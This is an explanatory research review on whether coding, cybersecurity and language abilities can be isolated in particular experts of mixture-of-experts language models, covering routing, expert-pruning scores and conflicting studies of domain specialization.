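# Can cybersecurity, coding and language capabilities be isolated in particular experts of a mixture-of-experts model?

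## What is an expert, and what would it mean to isolate a capability in one?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a language model whose layers contain many parallel networks, called experts. Only a few experts process each token (a word or part of a word). A model can therefore have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but use only a small fraction of them on each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are MoE models.

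The saving is in computation, not memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs them. A developer who only wants coding help might therefore save memory by keeping the coding experts and deleting the rest. A laboratory worried about cyberattacks might delete only the cybersecurity experts. Both plans assume that a capability, meaning the ability to perform a kind of task, sits in some experts and not in others. The name "expert" suggests this, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

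### One layer, step by step

A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector accumulates contributions from each layer. In an ordinary "dense" model, each layer has a single feed-forward network that processes every token. An MoE layer has many smaller ones and a router that picks among them.

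The router is little more than a table of weights with one row per expert. For a token with vector x, it multiplies each row by x and so obtains one score per expert, zᵢ. It picks the k experts with the highest scores. It then turns scores into routing weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that normalizes the weights over only the chosen experts, so those weights add up to one. Other models apply the softmax to all the experts before choosing, so the chosen weights add up to less than one unless the model rescales them. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (Do, Le and Tran, 2026) describes both variants. The difference matters when someone deletes experts.

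Each chosen expert now processes x. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe the usual design, which has three weight matrices, here G, U and D:

h = Swish(Gx) ⊙ Ux, and then E(x) = Dh

Swish is a smooth function that pushes strongly negative values towards zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The entries of h are the expert's neurons. The matrix D converts them into the expert's output, a vector with as many entries as x.

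Finally the layer adds up the outputs of the chosen experts, each multiplied by its routing weight. Many models also have a shared expert, which processes every token whatever the router chooses. With S for the shared expert, the layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x) + S(x)

where the sum covers the k chosen experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, use this form, and they also give the standard load-balancing loss, a penalty during training that pushes the router to use all experts about equally:

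L = n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here n is the number of experts available to the router, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens it sends to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability it assigns to expert i. With four experts and one choice per token, perfectly even use gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If every token goes to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4. Training adds a small multiple of this penalty to the main objective of next-token prediction, which moves the router towards even use and also affects how the experts come to divide the work.

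Real models are much larger than that. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 40 layers with 256 experts each, according to the model card reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6 35B A3B GGUF*. Each token passes through eight routed experts and one shared expert per layer. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) read the same layout directly from the model's files, after finding that secondary sources disagreed about the number of experts by a factor of two. According to *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), Mixtral-8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, while Kimi-K2 has 384 and uses eight, plus one shared expert.

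In the Qwen model, token vectors have 2,048 entries and each expert has 512 neurons, so an expert's three matrices hold about 3.1 million parameters. The model's 10,240 routed experts together hold about 32 billion of its 35 billion parameters. A single token uses 320 of these experts, which account for about one billion of the roughly three billion parameters the model uses per token. The other two billion or so are in attention, the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back, the shared experts and other parts that serve every token. If some coding skill is stored in those parts, selecting routed experts can't isolate it.

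The experts also have no labels. As Jha describes, the model's files store all the experts of a layer in one large block, and an expert is a position in that block. Researchers refer to experts by number. For example, *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) singles out expert 92 of layer 2 in the older Qwen3-30B-A3B. The numbers don't correspond across layers, so expert 17 of layer 5 has no special connection to expert 17 of layer 6. The "coding experts", if there are any, would be a list of positions spread over 40 layers, and researchers would have to find them by measurement.

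### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that a model has coding experts could mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that the router sends text from a domain, such as code, law or Hebrew, to certain experts more often than it sends them other text. Researchers can check this without deleting anything from the model, by running text through it and recording which experts the router chooses. Do and colleagues define a domain-specific expert in this way. They take the share of an expert's tokens that matter most to the domain, subtract the share that do not, and multiply the result by how often the expert is active on the domain. An expert scores well on mathematics if it is often active on mathematical text and, within that text, tends to process the tokens that are important to the problem.

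A stronger claim is that a set of experts is a sufficient subset for coding, meaning that the model can still code after all the other experts are deleted.

The strongest claim is that a set of experts is a separable subset for coding, meaning that deleting it removes the model's ability to code and leaves its other abilities nearly intact. To test this claim, researchers delete the experts and then check that the model fails a coding test but still does nearly as well as before on a range of other tests.

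The experts used most for code may not be enough to process it on their own, because a program contains English words, numbers, brackets and ordinary logic, and those experts may handle only part of that. Wang and colleagues tested a similar question for school and university subjects, using a conventionally trained MoE model. For each subject, they kept only the experts most relevant to it. With a quarter of the experts left, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and with an eighth left it fell by about 15.

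Sufficiency does not imply separability either. The sufficient experts may be ones that every other task also needs, so deleting them would harm those tasks. Alternatively, the model may have a second group of experts that can do the same work, in which case deleting the first group does not remove the capability.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied neurons instead of whole experts. In six models, they ranked the neurons by their contribution on text from one domain and switched off the top 10% in every layer. Without the top code neurons, no model scored above 0.4% on either of two programming tests, one of which the intact Qwen3.5 model passes 98% of the time. Switching off a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points on any test, so the number of neurons removed does not by itself explain the loss.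 The models therefore need those neurons to code, but this does not show that coding is separable.

The experiment shows that the models need these neurons for coding, but it leaves open whether the models need them for other capabilities too. Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the domain whose neurons they had deleted, and the deleted neurons included any that also ranked high for other domains. Performance in mathematics or Chinese might therefore have collapsed along with coding.

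### Scoring and deleting experts

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained model. To choose which experts to delete, researchers usually run calibration text through the model and compute a score for each expert. Most scores use three quantities: the number of tokens Nⱼ for which the router chooses expert j, the expert's routing weight gⱼ on each of those tokens, and the length ‖fⱼ‖ of its output vector on each of them.

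| Score | Formula (sums over the tokens that expert j receives) | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Nⱼ | How often the router chooses the expert |
| SEER | Σ gⱼ | Its total routing weight |
| EAN | Σ ‖fⱼ‖ | The total size of its outputs |
| REAP | (1/Nⱼ) Σ gⱼ ‖fⱼ‖ | Routing weight times output size, averaged over its tokens |

Liu and colleagues noticed that all four are cases of one formula:

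Sⱼ = (1/Nⱼᵇ) Σ gⱼᵅ ‖fⱼ‖ᵝ

Setting b, α and β all to zero gives frequency, and setting them all to one gives REAP. Setting only α to one gives SEER, and setting only β to one gives EAN. Some methods, such as EASY-EP, a baseline in *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), add other factors. EASY-EP gives a token more weight the more the layer changes the direction of its vector.

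Frequency is the simplest score, but it can badly mislead. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert may receive a token and still output something close to zero. Lasby and colleagues, who devised REAP, object that frequency treats every active expert as an equal contributor. Suppose one expert receives 100 tokens, with a routing weight of 0.1 and an output of size 1 each time, and another receives only five, with a weight of 0.6 and an output of size 10. The first expert leads by 100 to 5 on frequency and by 10 to 3 on total routing weight. REAP multiplies routing weight by output size and averages the result over the tokens each expert receives, so the first expert scores 0.1 and the second scores 6. This averaging is meant to protect specialized experts that are rarely used but contribute a lot when they are.

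All these scores depend on the calibration text. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) found that changing the subject of that text altered the list of deleted experts four to nine times as much as using a fresh sample of general text did. A high score on code shows that an expert contributes a lot when the text is code, but not that it is a coding expert, because it may contribute just as much when the text is a recipe. Checking this requires scoring the expert on other text as well.

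Deleting an expert only requires removing its slice from the layer's block of weights and its row from the router. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) notes that the model keeps its architecture and needs no retraining. For the models in Jha's study, deletion is mathematically the same as keeping the expert but preventing the router from selecting it.

When an expert is deleted, the tokens it used to receive go to the surviving expert with the next-highest score. In an example from Ali and colleagues, the router assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four experts and sends each token to two of them. Before the deletion, the token goes to experts 1 and 2, with rescaled weights of 0.571 and 0.429. After expert 1 is deleted, the token still goes to two experts, now 2 and 3, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The deletion therefore removes expert 1's contribution, adds one from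 expert 3, and increases expert 2's weight.

The usual scores are computed from the intact model, so they omit the second and third of these changes. This shortcut is tolerable for ranking experts. Liu and colleagues compared two lists of the experts that look least useful, one based on lost contribution alone and one that also accounts for rerouting. Across four models, the lists mostly agreed on about 95% or more of the experts, and on roughly 85% in the worst case.

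But rescaling can also do harm. Some routers are trained with weights that do not add up to one. In the example, such a router would give experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.4 and 0.3. After the deletion, experts 2 and 3 can either keep their original weights of 0.3 and 0.2 or be scaled up to 0.5 and 0.333. Ali and colleagues found that scaling up, a common choice in software, lowered average accuracy by between 0.8 and 8.5 points on two models of this type. Part of the drop in accuracy after pruning may therefore come from mismatched scale rather than the loss of any particular knowledge.

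A few experts also matter far more than the rest. Researchers call them super experts because they produce extremely large values inside the network. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* identifies three among the 6,144 experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ali and colleagues selected half the experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite for deletion, based on how often each was used. The 832 they selected included the model's super expert, and deleting them all made the model collapse. When they spared the super expert and deleted the other 831, the model still averaged 60.6% on nine standard tests, compared with 67.2% when intact. Someone who deleted all 832 and ran only a coding test could have wrongly concluded that coding ability was isolated in those experts.

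### Four experts, two kinds of text

An invented example shows that some of the three claims can be true while others are false, even judging only by how many tokens go to each expert. The layer in this example has four experts and a router that picks one per token. Someone runs 100 tokens of code through it, then 100 tokens of general text, and counts how many tokens of each kind go to each expert.

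| Expert | Code tokens | General tokens | Code tokens per general token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 0.8 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 0.9 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The router clearly selects experts B and D more often on code than on general text. It selects B eight times as often, so a study of routing preferences would report B as a coding expert.

Suppose we want to make a small coding model by keeping only two experts. The two busiest on code, A and C, cover 80% of code traffic, but they also carry 95% of general traffic, so they are general-purpose experts rather than coding specialists. General text rarely uses B and D, the two experts most specific to code, but they cover only 20% of code traffic. If we kept only B and D, they would have to process the other 80% of code tokens, which they did not handle before.

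The same routing pattern also makes coding hard to remove, because no pair of experts in this layer handles most of the code traffic without also handling much of the rest. Deleting B and D leaves 80% of code traffic unaffected and removes the usual expert for only 5% of general traffic. Deleting A and C removes the usual expert for most of the code traffic, but also for nearly all the general traffic.

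However, the number of code tokens an expert handles doesn't show how much the model's coding ability depends on it. If B and D were deleted, their 20 code tokens would go to A and C, which might process them almost as well, in which case coding ability would barely drop. But B's eight tokens might be the closing brackets, which programs need in order to run. The token counts are the same in both cases, so researchers would have to test the pruned model on coding to find out how much of that ability it lost, and on other tasks to find out what else it lost.

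Jha tried the equivalent of keeping B and D on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by retaining the half of each layer's experts whose contribution was most specific to code. The pruned model solved 20% of a set of Python problems, compared with 89% for the intact model and 90% for a model that REAP pruned to the same size. Jha's explanation is that ranking by specificity removes the large, unspecialised experts that every kind of text, including code, depends on.

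## Do different subjects use different experts?

A router's choices are easy to record, and since 2024 researchers have compared them across subjects in many models. Some found that routers send mathematics, law and biology to nearly the same experts, while others found that each subject has its own experts. Much of this conflict arises because the researchers counted different things. All these studies address the weakest of the three claims, that routers send a subject to certain experts more often than to others.

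### Topics, syntax or single words

*Mixtral of Experts* (January 2024) reports a test of whether experts in Mixtral-8x7B specialize by subject. The model's developers ran parts of the Pile, a public collection of text sorted by source, through the model and counted how often the first, middle and last layers used each of their eight experts. In all three layers, the counts for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers were very similar. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only slightly. The choice of expert depended more clearly on syntax. The word "self" in Python code often went to a single expert, and indentation always went to the same experts, most noticeably in the first and last layers.

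A month later, *OpenMoE* (2024) reported a similar result for another open model, which had 32 experts per layer. Text from different sources spread about evenly over the experts, and so did four programming languages, from Python to assembly. Human languages separated more clearly, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports the same for Hebrew and English. *OpenMoE* also found that the router sent the token "ed", which ends many different words, to the same few experts whatever surrounded it. Related words were grouped too, with "have", "has" and "had" going mostly to one expert and "can", "will" and "would" to another.

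Expert 21 handled many tokens from both code and mathematics because the router tended to send it equals signs, the word "and" and line breaks, which are more common in those subjects than elsewhere. Someone who only counts tokens by subject could mistake such an expert for a coding expert.

The OpenMoE developers found the same fixed routing patterns in DeepSeekMoE, an early model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, but not in Mixtral. They suspect that Mixtral's developers built it from an ordinary dense model, so its experts began as near copies of each other. If that is right, Mixtral is a poor guide to models trained with separate experts from the start.

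Later work found that context matters too, at least in deeper layers. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) compared the experts that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used for the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a coding context. The first layer used mostly the same experts both times, and the overlap shrank in later layers. Wang et al. think OpenMoE's rigid routing came from too little training. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) describes a similar progression in a model writing code, with routing depending mainly on token identity in the first layers and context mattering most in the middle layers.

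Other reports from 2024 did show a division by subject. DeepSeek's engineers had switched to smaller, more numerous experts and added shared experts for common knowledge, so that the remaining experts could specialize. *OLMoE* (2024) analyzed specialization by domain and vocabulary in OLMoE-1B-7B, whose router picks eight of 64 experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite that analysis, along with the report on the larger DeepSeek-V3, as evidence that text from different domains activates markedly different experts. This is compatible with what OpenMoE's developers saw in DeepSeekMoE, because subjects differ in vocabulary, so a router that sorts by token will also sort by subject to some degree.

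The router's design also affects how subjects are divided among experts. *ReMoE* (2024) compares two small models with eight experts per layer. In the model with a conventional router, most experts received a roughly uniform mix of domains. The other model's router, which can vary the number of experts it uses, sent more than half of all tokens from arXiv, GitHub and Stack Exchange to one expert in a middle layer. That expert received scientific papers written in LaTeX as well as code, so it was not specifically a coding expert.

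Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated Mixtral's analysis on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. For each expert and each source they computed

preference = (source's share of the expert's tokens) / (source's share of all tokens)

If GitHub supplies 5% of all tokens and 15% of an expert's tokens, that expert's preference for GitHub is 3. Most of these ratios were close to one or somewhat below it, whereas if each source had its own experts, most would be near zero and a few would be very high. Some experts did strongly prefer GitHub or arXiv. Lasy and colleagues conclude that an expert usually serves many narrow and unrelated features. Zhou and colleagues counted neurons instead of tokens. In every layer they tested, each domain had some experts with more than their share of its neurons. A layer can therefore contain a few specialists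 even when most of its experts have no strong preference.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (January 2026) argued in *The Illusion of Specialization* that subjects share nearly all of their most important experts. They tested three models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they regrouped into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law.

For each question they recorded the probability that the router assigned to every expert in a layer, and they averaged these probabilities over all the questions in a domain. They then listed the top k experts for each domain, where k is the number that the model normally uses per token. To compare the lists A and B of two domains, they used the Jaccard similarity:

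J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two lists of experts is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of eight with seven experts in common score 7/9, or 0.78.

| Model | Experts per layer | k | Average overlap | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
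| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.53 |

So in Qwen3-30B-A3B, two domains typically share seven or all eight of their top eight experts. Two random lists of eight from its 128 experts would share 0.5 experts on average and score about 0.03. The minimum score of 0.53, presumably the average for the layer where domains overlap least, still corresponds to five or six shared experts.

Wang, Xu and colleagues call the recurring experts a standing committee. To be a candidate, an expert must rank in the top k for more than 80% of the domains, meaning at least eight of the nine. They then keep the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. The committees have one to five members per layer, and a member receives at least ten times as much routing weight as the average non-member.

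Their layer-by-layer figures don't support their further claim that the committees consistently capture the majority of the routing weight. The committee holds more than half the weight in ten of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 MoE layers, five of Qwen3's 48 and none of OLMoE's 16. The highest share is 70.5%, for four experts in a deep layer of the DeepSeek model.

A larger problem with the design is that, by default, Wang, Xu and colleagues read the routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end the same way whatever the subject, with the last answer option or a cue such as "Answer:". The words about chemistry or contract law come earlier and influence the last token only through attention. The model also has to produce the same kind of output at that point for every subject, a letter. So an overlap of 0.87 might mainly reflect the exam format that the nine domains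 share.

As a check, the team ran 1,000 web texts through DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Small committees of one to four experts appeared again, receiving between 12% and 66% of the routing weight, so a few experts can dominate outside an exam too. But the team grouped these texts by language instead of by subject and gave no Jaccard figures for them, so we can't tell from this check whether subjects share experts in ordinary prose. The paper lists web-text committees for 14 layers, with 28 members in total. Only eight of those members also belong to the exam committee for the same layer. Chance alone would produce about one match, so some members carry over, but most of the committee depends on the kind of text.

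The team also tested whether the committees matter by blocking the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct exam answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, depending on the layer, and in about a third of cases or more the model gave no valid answer. The team acknowledges that it did not try blocking other experts that are used equally often. This omission matters because Ali and colleagues found that whether this same model works or collapses can depend on a single super expert. *What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes two roles, and an expert can have one without the other. A router selects domain experts more often for a given subject, while disturbing driver experts changes the model's performance on it.

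### Contest problems in DeepSeek-R1

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, and suspected that Mixtral's eight experts had been too few to reveal specialists. They ranked each layer's experts by total routing weight (the SEER score), separately for competition mathematics from AIME, graduate-level science questions from GPQA and programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

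The 16 highest-scoring experts in a layer were mostly different for each of the three sets. Lists of 128 experts, half of the layer, overlapped more, but many experts still appeared on only one list. Some of that increase is expected by chance, since two random halves of a layer share 50% of their experts on average. The overlap was higher in the early layers than in the middle and late ones, which fits the idea that early layers do general work.

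Each subject's list of experts changed little between samples. With only five programming problems, Dong and colleagues found over 90% of the 128 experts that a larger sample selected, and with 25 they found 99%. Lists from four different sets of competition mathematics shared more than 84% of their experts. Deleting the experts that appeared on only one subject's list reduced performance on that subject far more than on the other two.

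It is harder to say whether the lists reflect subject or format, because the three sets differ in both. Mathematics comes with LaTeX notation, programming problems with code, and the science questions with answer options. OpenMoE's expert 21 shows how symbols alone can create an apparent subject preference. The four mathematics sets share a style as well as a subject, so their agreement could come from either. Dong and colleagues concluded from their pruning tests that different types of text within one domain use noticeably different experts. Comparing, say, a proof in symbols with the same proof in plain English would better separate subject from format.

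### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick take a step back and ask what could make two tokens go to the same experts at all. Their answer starts from the router's table of weights, here called W. For two tokens with vectors x₁ and x₂ (their "hidden states"), the routers' scores are Wx₁ and Wx₂, and the difference between them satisfies

‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, their scores must be nearly the same too.

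The researchers sharpen this bound by taking the data into account. Token vectors have thousands of entries, but most of their variation lies along a smaller number of directions. Let Π be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along the r most important directions. Any difference d = x₁ − x₂ splits into Πd and the remainder d − Πd. Applying W to both parts, and using the fact that a sum is never longer than its parts combined, gives

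‖Wd‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ ‖Πd‖ + ‖W(d − Πd)‖

In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 1,200 of the 2,048 directions capture nearly all of the difference between tokens, so the last term is close to zero. The rest depends on how far apart the tokens are along those directions and how strongly the router responds to them.

On this account, the router sends subjects to different experts only to the extent that the model represents them differently. Experiments on five models support this. Tokens with similar vectors always had similar router scores, but tokens with different vectors sometimes did too. The same held for longer passages, in a comparison of 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones. Pairs of texts from different collections tended to differ more in both their representations and the experts they used, which would explain the division by subject that OLMoE's developers saw.

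The abstract describes similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use. The mathematics supports only sufficiency, because different hidden states can still lead to the same experts. Even similar hidden states can lead to different experts, because the router picks the highest scores and a tiny change can swap two experts that are nearly tied. When the team discarded all but the 1,200 most important directions, most tokens kept their top expert, but more than 40% changed their sixth.

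A second result concerns load balancing. Suppose that each token's vector is μ + ξᵢ, where μ is common to all tokens in a training batch and the individual parts ξᵢ average out to zero. Take a simplified penalty equal to the squared distance between the average routing probabilities and perfectly even use, 1/n for each of n experts. When scores are small, the softmax is approximately linear, so the individual parts cancel in the average. The penalty becomes

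L ≈ (1/n²) ‖Wμ − m‖²

where m is the average entry of Wμ, subtracted from each entry. It reaches zero when μ adds the same amount to every expert's score. Adding the same amount to every score changes neither the ranking nor the routing weights, so the penalty trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens have in common.

This could explain why some models divide work by subject and others don't. If a batch consists entirely of code, the features that mark text as code belong to μ, and the penalty makes the router less likely to use them. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that a small batch contains few subjects, but the penalty still pushes the router to spread them over all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite earlier experiments by Qiu and colleagues, in which models balanced over small batches used the same experts for every topic.

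They did not train models to test this explanation. They found that gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with such a penalty, suppresses the shared direction in its deeper layers, while Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which balance their experts by another method, do not. Those two models were also trained with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), so the penalty may not be the cause of the difference.

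The geometric account predicts routing from the model's internal representation, which need not follow human categories. To show this, the team ran solutions to 30 math competition problems, written by 60 different AI models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounts for 80% of expert use. When different AI models solved the same problem, the sets for their solutions had a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.6, well below the similarity when one model solved the same problem repeatedly. Solutions by one model to different problems had about the same similarity of 0.6, so the experts used depended about as much on who wrote the solution as on which problem it solved.

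A model can also use different experts for reading and writing. While reading, gpt-oss-20b activated nearly the same experts in its deeper layers for a difficult exam question as for a passage on the history of Wimbledon. As it answered the exam question, its expert use moved away from that of the Wimbledon passage. The team then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, using a single handwritten paragraph to choose them. Prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four topics, but substantially on text that included answers.

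They attribute this collapse to gpt-oss-20b beginning most answers with similar words, which its last layers already start computing while it processes the prompt. They did not see the collapse in ERNIE-4.5, which lacks the same reasoning format, and it weakened in gpt-oss-20b when they removed the chat formatting. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that examines only prompts, especially one that examines the last token of an exam question. The team thinks the standing committee may reflect syntax that the exam questions share or general internal computation.

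### How the same model can give opposite answers

Whether different subjects appear to use different experts depends heavily on the score. In the invented four-expert layer of the previous section, code and general text have the same two busiest experts, so their Jaccard similarity with a cut-off of two is 1, even though expert B is used much more for code than for general text. One researcher could use these counts to report that the layer has no specialists, and another could use them to report that it has a coding expert.

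Dong and colleagues saw the same effect with real scores, finding more overlap between subjects when they replaced total routing weight with their own score, EASY-EP. They suggest that EASY-EP picks up experts with large outputs, which may be similar across subjects. Replacing routing weight with simple frequency made little difference, since about 90% of the experts selected by the two scores were the same.

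The number of experts limits how specialized each one can be. If Mixtral's eight experts were used equally, each would handle a quarter of all tokens, because the router picks two experts per token. An expert could then handle only code if code made up at least a quarter of the text. In a layer with 256 experts and eight picked per token, each expert's share is about 3%, so experts could specialize more narrowly. They don't necessarily do so, since most experts in gpt-oss-20b are used about equally across subjects.

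The cut-off and the measure of overlap also matter. If two lists of equal length have 75% of their experts in common, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.6. The table shows all the main results as the share of experts that two lists have in common, next to the share expected by chance.

| Study | Experts on each list | Comparison | In common | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 8 of 128 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | Nine exam domains, last token | About 93% | 6% |
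| Dong and colleagues | 16 of 256 (DeepSeek-R1) | Mathematics, science, code | Few | 6% |
| Dong and colleagues | 128 of 256 (DeepSeek-R1) | Four mathematics sets | Over 84% | 50% |

Committee membership is also sensitive to the cut-off, k. When Wang, Xu and colleagues lowered k in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the original committee members remained. Fewer than 30% remained when they raised it to 12 or 16.

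The sharpest conflict is between the first two rows of the table, whose results differ almost completely. The cut-off can't explain this, because both rows cover the top 6% of a layer's experts, ranked by routing weight. The models differ, so the much larger DeepSeek-R1 may simply be more specialized. But the methods differ too. Wang, Xu and colleagues measured routing at one token at the end of prompts with a common format, which favors overlap. Dong and colleagues added up routing over every token of problems that differ in notation as well as subject, which favors separation. Both results could even hold within one model, since gpt-oss-20b used the same deep experts to process text about Wimbledon and an exam question, then used different ones to answer the question.

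## If experts do not divide the work by subject, how do they divide it?

A router may well sort tokens by something finer than subject, and three teams proposed different answers in 2026. Herbst and colleagues argued in April that an expert carries out a narrow operation, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the markup language that scientists use for formulas. Lasy and colleagues argued in October that each expert serves a collection of small, unrelated features. Zhou and colleagues argued in November that models organize subjects by neuron, with each subject's neurons spread over experts that also serve other subjects.

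### One neuron, one concept?

Herbst and colleagues began by studying the neurons inside experts. In a dense model, a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept is often spread over many neurons. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. An expert processes only part of the text, so it might have fewer concepts to represent.

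To test this, the team used sparse probing, which measures how few neurons are enough to detect a concept. Take the concept "this token is part of a superscript". The researchers collect tokens, half of them from superscripts, and compute for each neuron j

aⱼ = |average activation on superscripts − average activation on other tokens|

They keep the k neurons with the largest aⱼ and train a simple linear classifier to recognize superscripts from those k activations alone. They then score the classifier on tokens it has not seen. The score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of flagged tokens that really are superscripts) with recall R (the share of superscripts that the classifier flags):

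F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the score is close to 1 with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept.

The team did this for 58 concepts in six MoE models and six dense ones. The concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code and ten simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. The gap was largest when probes used only one neuron. Those on MoE experts often scored almost perfectly, while those on dense models did poorly. Probes also did better on models with sparser routing. They scored higher on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts for each token, than on Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter. The team matched most pairs of models by the number of parameters they use per token, which leaves the MoE models with more parameters in total. That larger total does not seem to explain the result, because OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has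 about the same total and uses seven times as many parameters per token.

However, the comparison favors MoE models in two ways. For each concept, the team tried every layer of the dense models and every expert of the MoE models, and reported the best result. OLMoE has 16 × 64 = 1,024 experts and OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward networks, so the MoE model had 32 times as many chances. The team also probed each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90% of the sampled tokens reaching an expert are superscripts, a probe that labels every token a superscript has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.95. The experiment is good evidence that MoE models contain some very clean detectors, but weaker evidence about what a typical expert does.

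### Putting labels on experts

Herbst and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write the descriptions of whole experts. They searched two million tokens of varied text for the snippets in which an expert's routing weight times the size of its output peaked highest. They gave Gemini 20 of these snippets, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely at those peaks. They found these words with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the mixture-of-experts model's final vector into scores for the next token.

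Gemini then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. To check the label, the team showed Gemini ten more snippets from that expert and ten from other experts in the same layer, and asked which ones fit the label. Across 14 layers of three models, most experts scored above 0.8 on this test.

Many of the labels describe jobs much narrower than a subject. In OLMoE, an expert in layer 1 continues chemical word endings such as "-amine". An expert in ERNIE-4.5 helps predict what follows "and" or "or". Qwen3 has an expert for the provinces, counties and districts of Iran, and OLMoE has one for the rules of role-playing games. A few experts come closer to covering a subject, such as one in OLMoE that works mostly on patents and legal documents.

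Routing counts can miss an expert's specialty, as with expert 17 in OLMoE's last layer, which closes LaTeX brackets. The team sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens and compared the expert's distribution over clusters with the average for its layer. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With 5,000 clusters, the divergence was only 0.065 for the tokens the expert received but 0.349 for the tokens its output promoted. The expert receives variables, commands and punctuation of many kinds, but it mostly promotes closing braces.

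In OLMoE's late layers, the output scores were far higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues take this as evidence that late experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects, but the evidence is weak because the score tends to rise with the number of clusters whatever an expert does. Merging two clusters can hide a difference between distributions but can't create one. The ten clusters also aren't subjects. One consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", so a low score over these clusters doesn't rule out a preference for, say, biology.

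The team ran a causal check on 30 OLMoE experts. Gemini wrote 20 test sentences for each expert, working only from the expert's label. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers calculated how much each expert in the layer added to the model's score for the target. In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router passed over the labeled expert 80% of the time.

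OLMoE's router picks eight of 64 experts per token, so reaching the top eight mostly means that the router picked the expert at all. A randomly chosen expert would go unpicked for 87.5% of tokens, so the 80% figure is roughly what chance would give. The labels do predict when the router will use an expert, since chance would select it for only one token in eight. But the team measured contributions in the intact model without removing any experts, so the model might well still close its LaTeX brackets without expert 17.

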